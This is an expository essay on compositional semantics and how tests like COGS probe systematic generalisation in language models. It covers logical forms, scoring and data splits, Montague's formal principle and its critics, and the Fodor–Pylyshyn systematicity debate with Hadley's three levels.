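# Compositional semantics as a test of systematic generalisation in language models, and what such tests show about understanding

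## Background: sentence meaning, logical forms and how models are tested

Compositional semantics is the part of linguistics that studies how a sentence gets its meaning from its words and how they combine. Machine-learning researchers use it to test language models. In a typical test, a model is trained on a word in only some kinds of sentence, then has to interpret that word in another kind. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is one such test, built from a fragment of English. In its training data, the noun "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". The model must then give the meaning of "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

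An English speaker who knows the words has no trouble with that sentence. Researchers can test whether a trained network does by counting its correct answers, but the result is harder to interpret. A model that answers correctly may have built the meaning from its parts, or it may have learned a narrower trick, such as copying whichever noun follows the verb into a certain slot of the answer. If it was trained on a good part of the web, it has probably also processed many sentences with "hedgehog" as the object. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, since a model can misinterpret the sentence or just make a mistake in the notation. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what counts as "the meaning" in such a test, how researchers mark the answer, and what data the model was exposed to beforehand.

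### Truth conditions and denotation

Formal semantics studies meaning with tools from logic and set theory. It usually starts from a sentence's truth conditions, the situations in which the sentence would be true. The textbook *Invitation to Formal Semantics* (Coppock and Champollion, 2024) motivates this approach with a point from the linguist Barbara Partee that a person can know what a sentence means without knowing whether it is true, so long as they can tell the situations that make it true from those that make it false.

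Words and phrases contribute to truth conditions through their denotations. The denotation of an expression is whatever it picks out in a given situation. A name picks out an individual, a common noun picks out a set of individuals, and a verb like "like" picks out a set of ordered pairs. Suppose a garden contains one baby, one hedgehog and one cat. The baby likes the hedgehog, the cat likes the baby, and there is no other liking going on. In this garden "hedgehog" denotes a set with one member, and "like" denotes two pairs, baby–hedgehog and cat–baby. "The baby likes the hedgehog" is true there because the pair baby–hedgehog is in the set. "The hedgehog likes the baby" is false because the reverse pair is missing. In another garden the denotations may differ, and the truth values with them. (Logicians call the mathematical description of such a garden a "model", which has nothing to do with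 a language model.)

Truth conditions don't capture all of meaning, as Coppock and Champollion acknowledge. Questions and commands arguably have no truth conditions. "Sue has a twin" and "Sue is a twin" are true in exactly the same situations, but if the next sentence is "She's at boarding school", "she" is most naturally the twin after the first sentence and has to be Sue after the second. The equations 2 + 2 = 4 and e^(iπ) = −1 also have the same truth conditions, since both are true in every situation, yet many people know only the first. These limits matter little for a plain factual sentence about a baby and a hedgehog, but they do matter when success on such sentences is used to support a claim about understanding language in general.

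### Logical forms and lambda notation

Semanticists often translate an English sentence into a formula before relating it to situations. The formula belongs to an artificial language whose rules specify exactly which situations make each formula true. A formula that represents a sentence's meaning is called its logical form. For example, the logical form of "Agnetha loves Björn" is `loves(a, b)`, where `a` stands for Agnetha and `b` for Björn.

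That takes care of the whole sentence, but the parts need meanings as well, because the principle of compositionality makes the meaning of the whole depend on them. What does "loves Björn" mean by itself? The logician Gottlob Frege's answer was that it is something incomplete, with an empty place waiting for a name. The Greek letter lambda, in a notation due to another logician, Alonzo Church, marks the empty place:

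`λx.loves(x, b)`

This is a function. Give it an individual, and it returns "true" if that individual loves Björn and "false" otherwise. The verb alone has two empty places, so it is a function that takes two arguments, one after the other:

`λy.λx.loves(x, y)`

The object goes in first, because in English the verb and its object form a phrase that then combines with the subject. Replacing `y` with `b` gives `λx.loves(x, b)`, the meaning of "loves Björn". Replacing `x` with `a` then gives `loves(a, b)`, the meaning of the sentence. If Björn is the subject and Agnetha the object, the result is `loves(b, a)`, which can be false when `loves(a, b)` is true.

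"Like" works the same way, and its function doesn't restrict which individuals can replace `y`. On this account, somebody who has the function for "like" and the denotation of "hedgehog" already has what they need to interpret "liked the hedgehog", even if they have never heard the noun after a verb. The theory can therefore supply a correct answer for a sentence that is not in the training data, which makes it possible to build a test around such sentences.

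Kim and Linzen use a notation that looks different, though the idea carries over. Their formulas treat liking as an event, and state who plays which role in it. By the conventions of their dataset, "The baby liked the hedgehog" comes out as:

`*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`

Here `x2` is an event of liking. Its agent, roughly the one who does the liking, is the baby. Its theme, the one the liking is directed at, is the hedgehog. The asterisk stands for "the", and the numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. In the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake", the hedgehog's variable fills the agent slot. For the test sentence, the model has to put the hedgehog's variable in a theme slot, which it has never had to do with this noun before.

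### Semantic parsing and exact match

Semantic parsing is the task of mapping a sentence to a logical form. Engineers used it long before anyone tested neural networks this way. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example "What is the largest prime less than 10?" A parser turns the question into `max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10))`, the largest member of the set of primes below ten, and a separate program runs the formula and returns 7. Liang points out that one can understand the question without working out the answer, which is a fair reason to grade a parser on its formula rather than on the answer.

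Programmers wrote the rules by hand in early systems, such as the 1970s-style programs that answered questions about moon rocks or moved toy blocks. A rule for grammatical objects therefore applied to every noun in the system's dictionary. A learned parser instead has to infer the mapping from sentences to formulas from example pairs. Kim and Linzen observe that rule-based parsers generalise to new combinations by design, while a standard neural network's ability to do so can only come from what it learns and from the biases of its architecture.

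The most common way to mark the output is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol matches the reference answer. This is easy to automate and requires no human judgement, but it can reject answers that have the same meaning as the reference. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (Funakura, Kim and Mineshima, 2025) notes that exact match treats "p and q" as different from "q and p", and fails a formula that differs from the reference only in the names of its variables. These differences don't matter to a semanticist. In the approach of Richard Montague, the logician who founded the field around 1970, equivalent formulas are equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) describes the translation into logic as a convenience that the theory could in principle do without.

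One remedy is to fix in advance how each formula is written. Kim and Linzen sort the parts of each formula and number the variables by word position, so that every sentence has one expected string and a model can learn the convention. Exact match still counts a nearly correct answer as wrong. Kim and Linzen give an example in which the answer to "Paula packed" lacks only the closing bracket, and it is scored as an error, just as it would be if it named the wrong person.

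Another remedy is to give partial credit for the pieces two formulas share. But this can give the same score to answers that differ in how wrong they are, as Funakura and colleagues show with two pairs of formulas. In one pair, the reference describes a jump and the answer describes a high jump. In the other, the reference has somebody eating and the answer has somebody being eaten. Both answers score 0.5 on the overlap measure they examine, although the high jump at least entails the jump, while swapping eater and eaten is the mistake that a hedgehog test is meant to catch. They propose checking both formulas with an automated theorem prover, a program that tests whether each one follows logically from the other.

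### Random and withheld splits

A model may have memorised the sentences it was trained on, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. Researchers therefore divide their data into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which it does not see until training is over.

The simplest way to divide the data is to split the examples at random into a training set and a test set. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes how, for decades, researchers commonly required only that the training and test data be different, and lists a series of studies in which models with top scores on random splits failed on other material. This can happen because the test sentences in a random split are new as whole sentences, but their words and constructions are distributed in much the same way as in the training set. If the hedgehog data were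 split at random, some sentences with "hedgehog" as object would almost certainly be in the training set. A model could then do well by learning about "hedgehog" as subject and "hedgehog" as object separately, without connecting the two.

A withheld split prevents this. The researcher removes every example of one kind from the training set, then tests the model on that kind. The withheld pairing, here "hedgehog" with the object position, is called a held-out combination. The training data must still contain evidence from which the model could work out how to handle it. In this case, they include "hedgehog" as a subject and other nouns as both subjects and objects, which shows that a noun phrase can go in either position.

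Kim and Linzen use both kinds of test set, and comparing the two scores is more informative than either score alone. A model that fails the random test has not learned the task, so we would expect it to fail with hedgehogs too. If it passes the random test but fails the withheld one, it has learned something about the task that does not extend to the new combination.

### Transformers, and four ways to prepare one

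Most systems tested this way today are language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce text, the model picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats. It does this with a neural network, which turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The network is usually a Transformer, a design introduced in 2017 for machine translation. In each layer of a Transformer, an operation called attention adds information to each token's list from the lists for other tokens, in proportions that depend on learned weights. The list for "hedgehog" can then reflect that "liked" comes before it. Nobody writes a lambda function or a rule about objects into the network, so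 anything in it that does the same job came from training, which gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

Training from scratch means starting with random weights and using only the benchmark's own training data. Kim and Linzen did this with a Transformer of about 9.5 million weights and 24,155 training examples. Its task was narrower than a language model's, with one half of the network reading the sentence and the other half writing the formula, token by token. The great advantage of this method is control over the training data, since anyone can search the training file and confirm that "hedgehog" never occurs in it as an object. The drawback is that the network has no other source of information, so "hedgehog" is an arbitrary symbol unconnected to any facts about the animal. The network's score is evidence about how this sort of network learns from this amount of data.

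Before a language model is trained or tested on a benchmark, developers pretrain it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of general text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer, and solve problems whose answers a program can check. The training text of a model like this very likely includes sentences in which somebody saw, fed or liked a hedgehog. Withholding such sentences from the benchmark therefore no longer makes the combination new to the model, although the notation may well be new.

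Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model's weights on examples of the task. Funakura and colleagues fine-tuned two models from T5, a family of pretrained Transformers, with fifty passes through 2,392 pairs of sentences and formulas. The withheld split is still a useful test here, since the model has to learn the formulas from data with a gap in it, but the model has already learned a great deal of English from pretraining. A good score could therefore result as much from the pretraining text as from the benchmark.

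Prompting does not change the model's weights. The researcher puts a few solved examples into the model's input, followed by the sentence to interpret. Funakura and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 five pairs each time, along with some basic conventions of the notation. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning, and its effects end with the conversation. How much the model learns from the examples is debatable. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, and suggest that the main benefit is to show the task and the format of the output. If that is right, a model that handles the hedgehog after five examples probably learned how English objects work during its earlier training, not from those five. Five sentences also leave out nearly all the words in a test set, so there is little difference between what the researcher withheld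 on purpose and what did not fit in the prompt. Current models also write out steps of reasoning by default before they answer, so they can work through the sentence in prose first, whereas Kim and Linzen's small Transformer had to begin with the formula.

Pretraining can also count against a model. The grammar that generated Kim and Linzen's test set takes little account of which verbs make sense with which nouns, so it produces sentences like "A hero shortened Lina". They expected this to be harmless for models trained from scratch, but warned that it might cause problems for models pretrained on real language. Unlike a model trained only on the benchmark, a pretrained model has learned how words like "hero" and "shorten" are normally used. It may therefore get the sentence wrong because the meaning is so unlikely, even if it is able to combine the parts correctly.

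## The principle of compositionality, stated exactly

Semanticists usually state the principle of compositionality in a form due to Barbara Partee, which makes the meaning of a complex expression a function of two things: what its parts mean and how the syntax combines them. "Function" has its mathematical sense, so the same inputs always give the same output. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó notes in *The Case for Compositionality* (2008) that everyone reads the principle as if it ended with "that's all", meaning that nothing else is supposed to affect the meaning of the whole.

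Most people find this principle obvious, but it is harder to say what it rules out and whether a model that fails the hedgehog test has violated it. To answer those questions we need the exact version, which goes back to a 1970 paper by Montague.

### Montague's version

Montague treated syntax and semantics as two algebras. An algebra is a set of objects together with operations that make members of the set out of other members, as addition makes numbers out of numbers. In the syntactic algebra the objects are expressions and the operations are the rules of the grammar. In the semantic algebra the objects are meanings, and the operations combine meanings. A meaning function, `m`, takes each expression to its meaning. The language is compositional if `m` is a homomorphism, a mapping that matches the operations of one algebra with those of the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's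 *Compositionality* (2004) spells it out, there must be, for every syntactic rule `F`, a semantic operation `G` such that

`m(F(e1, ..., en)) = G(m(e1), ..., m(en))`

Here `e1` to `en` are the `n` expressions that the rule combines, and `F(e1, ..., en)` is the longer expression that results. The meaning of that longer expression, on the left side, equals the result of combining the meanings of its parts with `G`, on the right. The logarithm, familiar from school, is a homomorphism from multiplication to addition: log(x × y) = log x + log y.

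The rule determines `G`, so `G` must be the same operation whichever words the rule combines. Its only inputs are meanings, so if "brother" and "male sibling" mean the same, `G` cannot treat them differently. Both `F` and `G` may be undefined for some inputs. For example, no rule of English makes a sentence out of "most dogs" and "dog".

Ambiguity complicates the principle because a function can't give two values for one input. "Big dogs and cats" can mean that all the animals are big or that only the dogs are. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, therefore assign meanings to derivations, which record the rules that produced a string and the order in which they applied. "Big dogs and cats" has two derivations, so it can have two meanings.

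### "John loves Mary", step by step

Consider a language with two names, "John" and "Mary", the verb "loves", and two rules. `F1` puts a verb before a name to make a verb phrase, and `F2` puts a name before a verb phrase to make a sentence. Suppose John loves Mary and there is no other loving, so Mary does not love John and neither loves themselves.

The names denote two people, `john` and `mary`. The verb denotes the function from the previous section that takes its object first and its subject second. In this situation, if we give it `mary`, it returns a function that is true of `john` and false of `mary`. If we give it `john`, it returns a function that is false of both.

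The semantic operations do nothing except apply functions to arguments. `G1`, which goes with `F1`, applies the verb's meaning to the name's meaning. `G2`, which goes with `F2`, applies the verb phrase's meaning to the name's meaning. For "John loves Mary" we start with the verb phrase:

`m("loves Mary") = G1(m("loves"), m("Mary")) = m("loves")(mary)`

This is the function that is true of `john` and false of `mary`. Adding the subject gives

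`m("John loves Mary") = G2(m("John"), m("loves Mary")) = m("loves Mary")(john) = true`

For "Mary loves John", the verb phrase is

`m("loves John") = G1(m("loves"), m("John")) = m("loves")(john)`

which is false of both people, so

`m("Mary loves John") = G2(m("Mary"), m("loves John")) = m("loves John")(mary) = false`

Both sentences use the same three words and the same two rules, and differ only in where each name enters the derivation. Earlier theories could not capture this difference. Pagin and Westerståhl report that John Buridan, in the fourteenth century, took the signification of a complex expression to be the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. A sum is the same in any order, so on that theory "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would signify the same thing.

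### Exchanging synonyms

Compositionality can also be stated in terms of substitution, which makes it easier to look for counterexamples. If two expressions have the same meaning, then replacing one with the other never changes the meaning of the whole. Pagin and Westerståhl show that this is equivalent to the homomorphism version if every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful.

If `G` exists, exchanging synonyms doesn't change its inputs, so it doesn't change its output. For the converse, we assume that exchanging synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole, and we construct `G`. Given some meanings, we choose expressions that have those meanings, combine them with `F`, and let `G` return the meaning of the result. Corresponding expressions in any two choices are synonyms, so by our assumption the choice doesn't affect the meaning that `G` returns.

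A counterexample therefore consists of two expressions with the same meaning and a rule that produces different meanings from them. One is easy to find if the meaning of a sentence is just its truth value, as it was in the "loves" fragment. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero is identical to Cicero". Both are true, so on this view they are synonyms. Adding "necessarily" to the front of each makes the first false but leaves the second true. In 1947, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap addressed this problem by working with intensions. The intension of a sentence is a function that gives its truth value in every possible situation, and these two sentences have different intensions.

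That repair fails once we look at more than one sentence at a time. "He whistles" follows naturally after "A man is walking in the park" but not after "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", although those two sentences have the same truth conditions. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, takes this example from the semanticists Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. It raises the same problem as "Sue has a twin" did earlier. Groenendijk and Stokhof responded with a "dynamic" semantics, in which the meaning of a sentence includes what it makes available for later pronouns to refer to.

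Both times, semanticists kept the principle and changed what they counted as the meaning. If they can always do this, it is unclear whether any fact about a language could count against the principle.

### Is the principle empty?

A language without synonyms is compositional by default, since it has no pair of synonyms to exchange and so no possible counterexample. And it is very easy to get rid of synonyms. Westerståhl does it by replacing the meaning of every expression with a pair, made up of the expression itself and its old meaning:

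`m′(e) = ⟨e, m(e)⟩`

No two expressions now have the same meaning, so `m′` is compositional, and we can still recover the old meaning from the second element of the pair.

Westerståhl offers this triviality as a parody of a more elaborate result. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), proved that for any meaning function `m` whatever, there is a new function `μ` such that, where `s·t` is the expression `s` followed by the expression `t`,

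`μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t))` and `μ(s)(s) = m(s)`

The first equation makes the new meaning of a whole equal to the new meaning of its first part applied to the new meaning of its second, so function application is the only operation that combines meanings. The second lets us recover an expression's old meaning by applying its new meaning to the expression itself.

The construction makes each new meaning a lookup table. Zadrozny's example is "high seas", where "high" doesn't have its usual sense. The table for "high" maps "wall" to the meaning of "high wall", "seas" to the open sea, and every other word that can follow "high" to the meaning of the resulting phrase. Zadrozny admits that few people would like this definition, and compares it to specifying a function by saying that f(1) is 32, f(2) is 14732 and f(3) is 1. But it is still a function, which is all the principle requires. Requiring the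 meaning function to be computable does not rule out such tables, because they are computable whenever the original meanings are. The construction could even start by assigning meanings to letters instead of words.

In 1998 the philosophers Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier raised two objections, which Lappin and Zadrozny describe and answer in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. The first is that `μ` assigns functions where the language has meanings, so it is not a semantics for that language. The second is that if it is enough that the old meaning can be recovered, we might as well say that every expression means itself. That assignment is also compositional, and anyone who has `m` can recover the meaning from the expression, but we learn nothing from it about what any expression means. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that semanticists have replaced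 simple meanings with functions ever since Montague, who did this for names. They also point out that Zadrozny's table contains the old meaning, while the bare expression does not.

Suppose that `a` and `b` mean the same but `a·c` and `b·c` do not, which is a counterexample to compositionality. Zadrozny's construction removes the counterexample by giving `a` and `b` different tables, so that they no longer count as synonyms. Westerståhl objects that nobody has given a reason to think `a` and `b` differ in meaning. Lappin and Zadrozny answer that no compositional function could give them the same value, and that a version of the construction does give the same value to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. They say that demanding more would add a condition that the principle does not contain.

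They are right about that, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Westerståhl acknowledges that Zadrozny called the principle only "formally" vacuous and wanted further constraints. The principle excludes nothing by itself, but it excludes a good deal once we fix the grammar and which expressions are synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing the philosopher Josh Dever, similarly states that the principle has substance only in combination with constraints on the syntax, on the meanings of words and on the meanings of complex expressions.

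Zadrozny's own remedy was to restrict the combining operations, and the example is from arithmetic. Suppose a grammar builds numerals by adding digits on the right, so that 507 is 50 followed by 7. The value of the new numeral is always ten times the old value plus the digit. Now suppose the grammar adds digits on the left, so that 507 is 5 followed by 07. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values gives the right result, since the new digit counts for tens, hundreds or thousands depending on how long the rest is. In fact, no function of the two values does, because the grammar allows leading zeros. "7" and "07" both mean seven, but with a 5 in front they give fifty-seven and five hundred and seven. We can restore compositionality by adding digits on the right, or we can keep the grammar and say that a numeral means its value together with its length, so that "7" and "07" are no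 longer synonyms. Both solutions are legitimate, and which one is better depends on what else we want from the theory.

The logician Theo Janssen also proved in 1983 that any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by replacing the syntactic rules, provided that a program could list the expressions. Westerståhl objects that the replacement rules have nothing to do with the language's actual structure, and reports that Janssen agreed that such results don't help in finding interesting theories. Janssen nonetheless regarded compositionality as a rule of method rather than an empirical claim. Partee similarly called it a powerful working hypothesis that "can't be an empirical hypothesis all by itself". A Stanford University course handout describes her procedure as "working backward from intuitions". Semanticists start from what speakers judge whole sentences to mean, and look for word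 meanings and operations that would produce those judgements.

The method has been productive, but this is weaker evidence for the principle than it may seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that researchers may adopt a hypothesis because it is simple, or because they have to start somewhere, and arrive at a good theory even though the hypothesis did not contribute to its success.

### Idioms, quotation and context

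"Kick the bucket" can mean "die", which the ordinary meanings of "kick" and "bucket" don't explain. Substitution also fails if "pail" is a synonym of "bucket", because "kick the pail" can't mean "die". The simplest way to save the principle is to list the whole phrase in the dictionary as a single word, so that it has no parts for the principle to apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this begs the question unless we have some reason, apart from the meaning, to call the phrase a word. We would also have to do this often, since the linguist Ray Jackendoff puts the number of English idioms at around 25,000. Pagin and Westerståhl's *Compositionality II* mentions another option, a special rule that joins the words in the usual way but has its own semantic operation. The phrase then keeps its structure, but we need a second rule whose output looks exactly like that of the ordinary rule.

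"Pull strings" needs different treatment. Pagin and Westerståhl point out that it keeps its idiomatic meaning in "Strings were pulled to secure Henry his position", whereas "The bucket was kicked by John yesterday" has only its literal meaning. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, add "pull legal strings", in which "legal" seems to modify only "strings". This suggests giving "pull" and "strings" idiomatic meanings of their own and combining them by the normal rules. But the theory then needs a way to keep those meanings out of other phrases. Nefdt and Potts doubt that a fully compositional account would be accurate. They also argue that a semanticist may deliberately leave idioms non-compositional, as a claim about how idioms work, and that the possibility of a compositional analysis does not refute that claim.

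Quotation seems to be a counterexample to compositionality. The word "brother" has seven letters and the phrase "male sibling" has eleven, so exchanging these synonyms inside quotation marks can turn a true sentence into a false one. Pagin and Westerståhl's solution uses two meaning functions. One gives expressions their usual meanings, the other maps each expression to itself, and quotation marks signal a switch from the first to the second. The meaning of a sentence saying that John likes the word "Mary" then differs from that of "John likes Mary" only in containing the word instead of the woman. They suggest that a similar device could handle belief reports. If John has an odd idea of what pediatricians are, it may seem true that he believes Fred is a child doctor but false that he believes Fred is a pediatrician. The resulting principle is weaker, because it no longer guarantees that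 synonyms can be exchanged inside quotation marks or after "believes".

Some context-dependent words are compatible with compositionality. "I conquered Gaul" is true if Caesar says it and false if Cicero does, but "I" refers to a different person each time, so the change in the whole comes from a change in a part. Semanticists allow for this by stating the principle separately for each context. Cases are harder when the meaning of the whole seems to change and no part does. The philosopher Charles Travis imagined a brown maple leaf painted green. "This leaf is green" seems true if we are sorting leaves for decoration, and false if we are trying to identify the tree.

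The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three responses. We could say that the sentence is true both times and only misleading the second time, but this contradicts what speakers say. We could treat "green" as context-dependent, like "I", but we would then have to explain how context determines what the word contributes. Or we could accept that the words and their arrangement determine something less than a truth condition, which means giving up the simple account of sentence meaning that formal semantics started from.

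"It rains" needs another kind of repair, because its truth depends on where the speaker is, though neither "it" nor "rains" obviously refers to a place. Pagin and Westerståhl formulate a weaker principle in which `G` takes the context as an input as well as the meanings of the parts. This works, but it gives up the "that's all" that Szabó found at the end of the original principle.

### What a test has to add

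These points limit what the principle of compositionality can contribute to testing, but they don't make it useless. In *Semantic Compositionality*, Pelletier describes a semantics in which "My house is large" has its usual meaning but "My house is yellow" means that my turtle is yellow. The operation that combines subject and predicate works normally for size adjectives, but for colour adjectives it replaces the subject with the speaker's favourite pet. This operation is a mathematical function of the meanings of the parts, and it satisfies Montague's equation.

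We can do the same to the hedgehog. Let the operation that combines a verb with its object be

`G′(f, x) = f(x)`, except that `G′(f, hedgehog) = f(cat)`

With this operation, "The baby liked the hedgehog" means that the baby liked the cat. `G′` is consistent with every sentence in the training data, because none of them has a hedgehog as its object. A model that had learned `G′` would get the test sentence wrong while still interpreting it compositionally.

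We reject `G′` as gerrymandered because of assumptions that semanticists add to the principle. The philosopher David Lewis was attracted to a theory in which function application is the only operation that combines meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many standard works allow a few operations but count each new one against the theory. Szabó proposes that all possible human languages use the same function from structures and part meanings to whole meanings. He means this to exclude a language he calls Crypto-English, which is exactly like English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" have swapped meanings. Crypto-English satisfies Montague's equation if English does.

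We need assumptions of this kind to predict anything from examples. Zadrozny notes that for numerals built by adding digits on the right, three known values determine the value of every other numeral if the combining operation is a polynomial of degree one. With no limit on the degree, some polynomial will match any finite list of values, including wrong ones.

To have a correct answer for every item, then, a test needs a specific grammar, word meanings and combining operations. Westerståhl cites an algebraic fact that if each expression has only one derivation, any choice of word meanings and operations extends in exactly one way to the whole language. The logician Johan van Benthem had used this fact to argue that the principle is no real constraint. But semanticists also have to account for speakers' existing opinions about what complex expressions mean, and the meanings that result from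 a given choice may conflict with them. Kim and Linzen were free to choose the meanings and operations for their dataset, and their choices give "The baby liked the hedgehog" its one correct formula. A model that writes a different formula has departed from the semantics they chose, which is only one of many that satisfy the principle.

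## Systematicity in speakers, languages and learners

Compositionality is a property of a language and does not depend on what its speakers can do. The small language from the previous section, with two names and one verb, has four sentences: "John loves John", "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". A tourist could memorise two of them and their meanings from a phrase book without knowing what the other two mean, and the language would still be compositional.

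The tourist lacks systematicity. A speaker or model has this property if being able to understand some sentences goes with being able to understand others built from the same parts. If the tourist memorises all four sentences, she could still forget "Mary loves John" and know the other three. Researchers who test models usually measure a different property, systematic generalisation, which is a learner's correct interpretation of new combinations of parts it has learned. Systematic generalisation always depends on the training data. Having memorised all four sentences, the tourist understands the whole language but has not generalised, because there were no new sentences left to interpret.

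Speakers can be systematic even if their language is not compositional. If John were also called "Mark", and a sentence were negative whenever its subject and object started with the same letter, "John loves Mary" would mean that he loves her and "Mark loves Mary" would mean that he doesn't. Swapping two names for the same man would change the meaning, so the language would not be compositional. Yet anyone who knew the rule could interpret every sentence, and a learner could pick it up from some sentences and apply it to the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* argues similarly that English speakers' abilities could also be explained if meanings depended partly on how words sound.

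Finally, a learner can generalise without being systematic. Suppose we train a network on a set of sentences that leaves out "Mary loves John", and it still interprets that sentence correctly. If we train the same network on a different set, it understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The network generalised from the first set, but nothing about it guarantees that when it understands one of these sentences it will also understand the other. People who understand one do seem to understand the other, and researchers have long disputed what that tells us about the mind.

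### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The dispute goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They were attacking connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, much like the neural networks of today. They defended the older "classical" view that thinking operates on symbols that have parts, as logical formulas do. Their argument goes as follows:

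1. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".
2. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. Having a thought means being in a mental state that represents something.
4. The best explanation of why the two thoughts go together is that their mental representations are made of the same parts, and that each part means about the same in both.
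5. So mental representations have parts and structure, as sentences do.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the claim about understanding with their own example of a phrase book. Someone who learned English from it might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has this limitation. People do learn vocabulary piecemeal, though, and can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

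The move from language to thought is less secure. The philosopher Kent Johnson objects, in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004), that a language might be like a tool that can do more than its owner will ever be able to use it for. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, also finds that this step needs support. Fodor and Pylyshyn have another reason to think that thought is systematic, one that doesn't depend on language. They expect that an animal able to learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger, but they say only that they are "prepared to bet" on this, and cite no experiment.

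Connectionists agreed that thoughts are representations, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about the best explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the problem of lacking shared parts with a proposal by the network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, in which one element of a representation stands for John as the one who loves and another for John as the one who is loved. Nothing in this scheme connects the two elements, so a mind could have either without the other. A model that learned about "hedgehog" as subject and "hedgehog" as object separately would have the same problem.

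### The connectionist reply

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that critics mostly argued either that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that specialised networks can be more systematic than they claimed. Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so the two sides could not really be disagreeing about structure.

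Fodor and Pylyshyn had an answer to this, usually presented as a dilemma, and *Systematicity redux* gives both halves. If connectionism can't explain why thought is systematic, it is not an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains this by building a language of thought out of network units, it only describes how the classical theory is implemented and is not an alternative to it. An engineer who just wants a systematic network could accept the second option, but it is a defeat for anyone who wanted networks to replace symbols in psychology. By 1994 researchers had put forward several networks as meeting the challenge, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally unclear whether they did.

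Connectionists could say that all the networks in our heads happen to be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this and replied that somebody would then have to explain how nature produces only systematic networks. Training may be the explanation. Griffiths and colleagues report that new architectures alone did not fix the problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. They find better results in large language models, and in networks that practise on many small tasks until they learn new ones well. They conclude that such networks undermine the argument that human minds must use symbols in a way that networks don't.

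I think this weakens the claim that only a classical architecture could explain systematicity, but the dilemma remains, because a network may have become systematic by learning to implement symbols. Good answers can't show whether it did. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, while most tests measure only behaviour.

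### Hadley's three levels

We can ask how much generalisation a test requires before asking what is inside a network that passes it. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity by how far the test sentences differ from the training sentences. The examples below are small enough to check by hand.

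| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. |
| Quasi | Jane saw Tom. Mary saw Jane. Bob knows that Jane saw Mary. | Bob knows that Mary saw Tom. |
| Strong | The hedgehog ate the cake. The cat ate the cake. The baby liked the cat. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |

At the weak level, every word in the test sentence has already occurred in the same position, and only the combination is new. A learner can pass by memorising what each word contributes in each position. Quasi-systematicity adds sentences inside other sentences. For example, "Tom" has been an object in a simple sentence but never in an embedded one, so the learner has to treat the two kinds of object alike. Strong systematicity requires the learner to interpret a word in a position where it has never occurred, in a simple sentence or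 an embedded one. For instance, it has to apply what it learned about "hedgehog" as a subject when "hedgehog" is an object.

Hadley argues that people are strongly systematic. A child at the zoo who has just heard "this is an otter" may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", using the new word as a subject for the first time. The example is plausible but anecdotal. The child can also see the otter, whereas a network trained only on sentences and formulas has nothing comparable.

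The levels help in interpreting a high score. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained a network to say who did what to whom in sentences made from ten nouns and ten verbs, in active and passive forms. This gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 possible sentences. They trained the network on 1,750, and it got 97% of the other 250 right. Hadley points out that each noun is the first word of 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The training data would lack that noun in first position only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which is practically impossible if the split was random, as it seems to have been. So the training data almost certainly contained every word in every position, and the 97% score is evidence only of weak systematicity.

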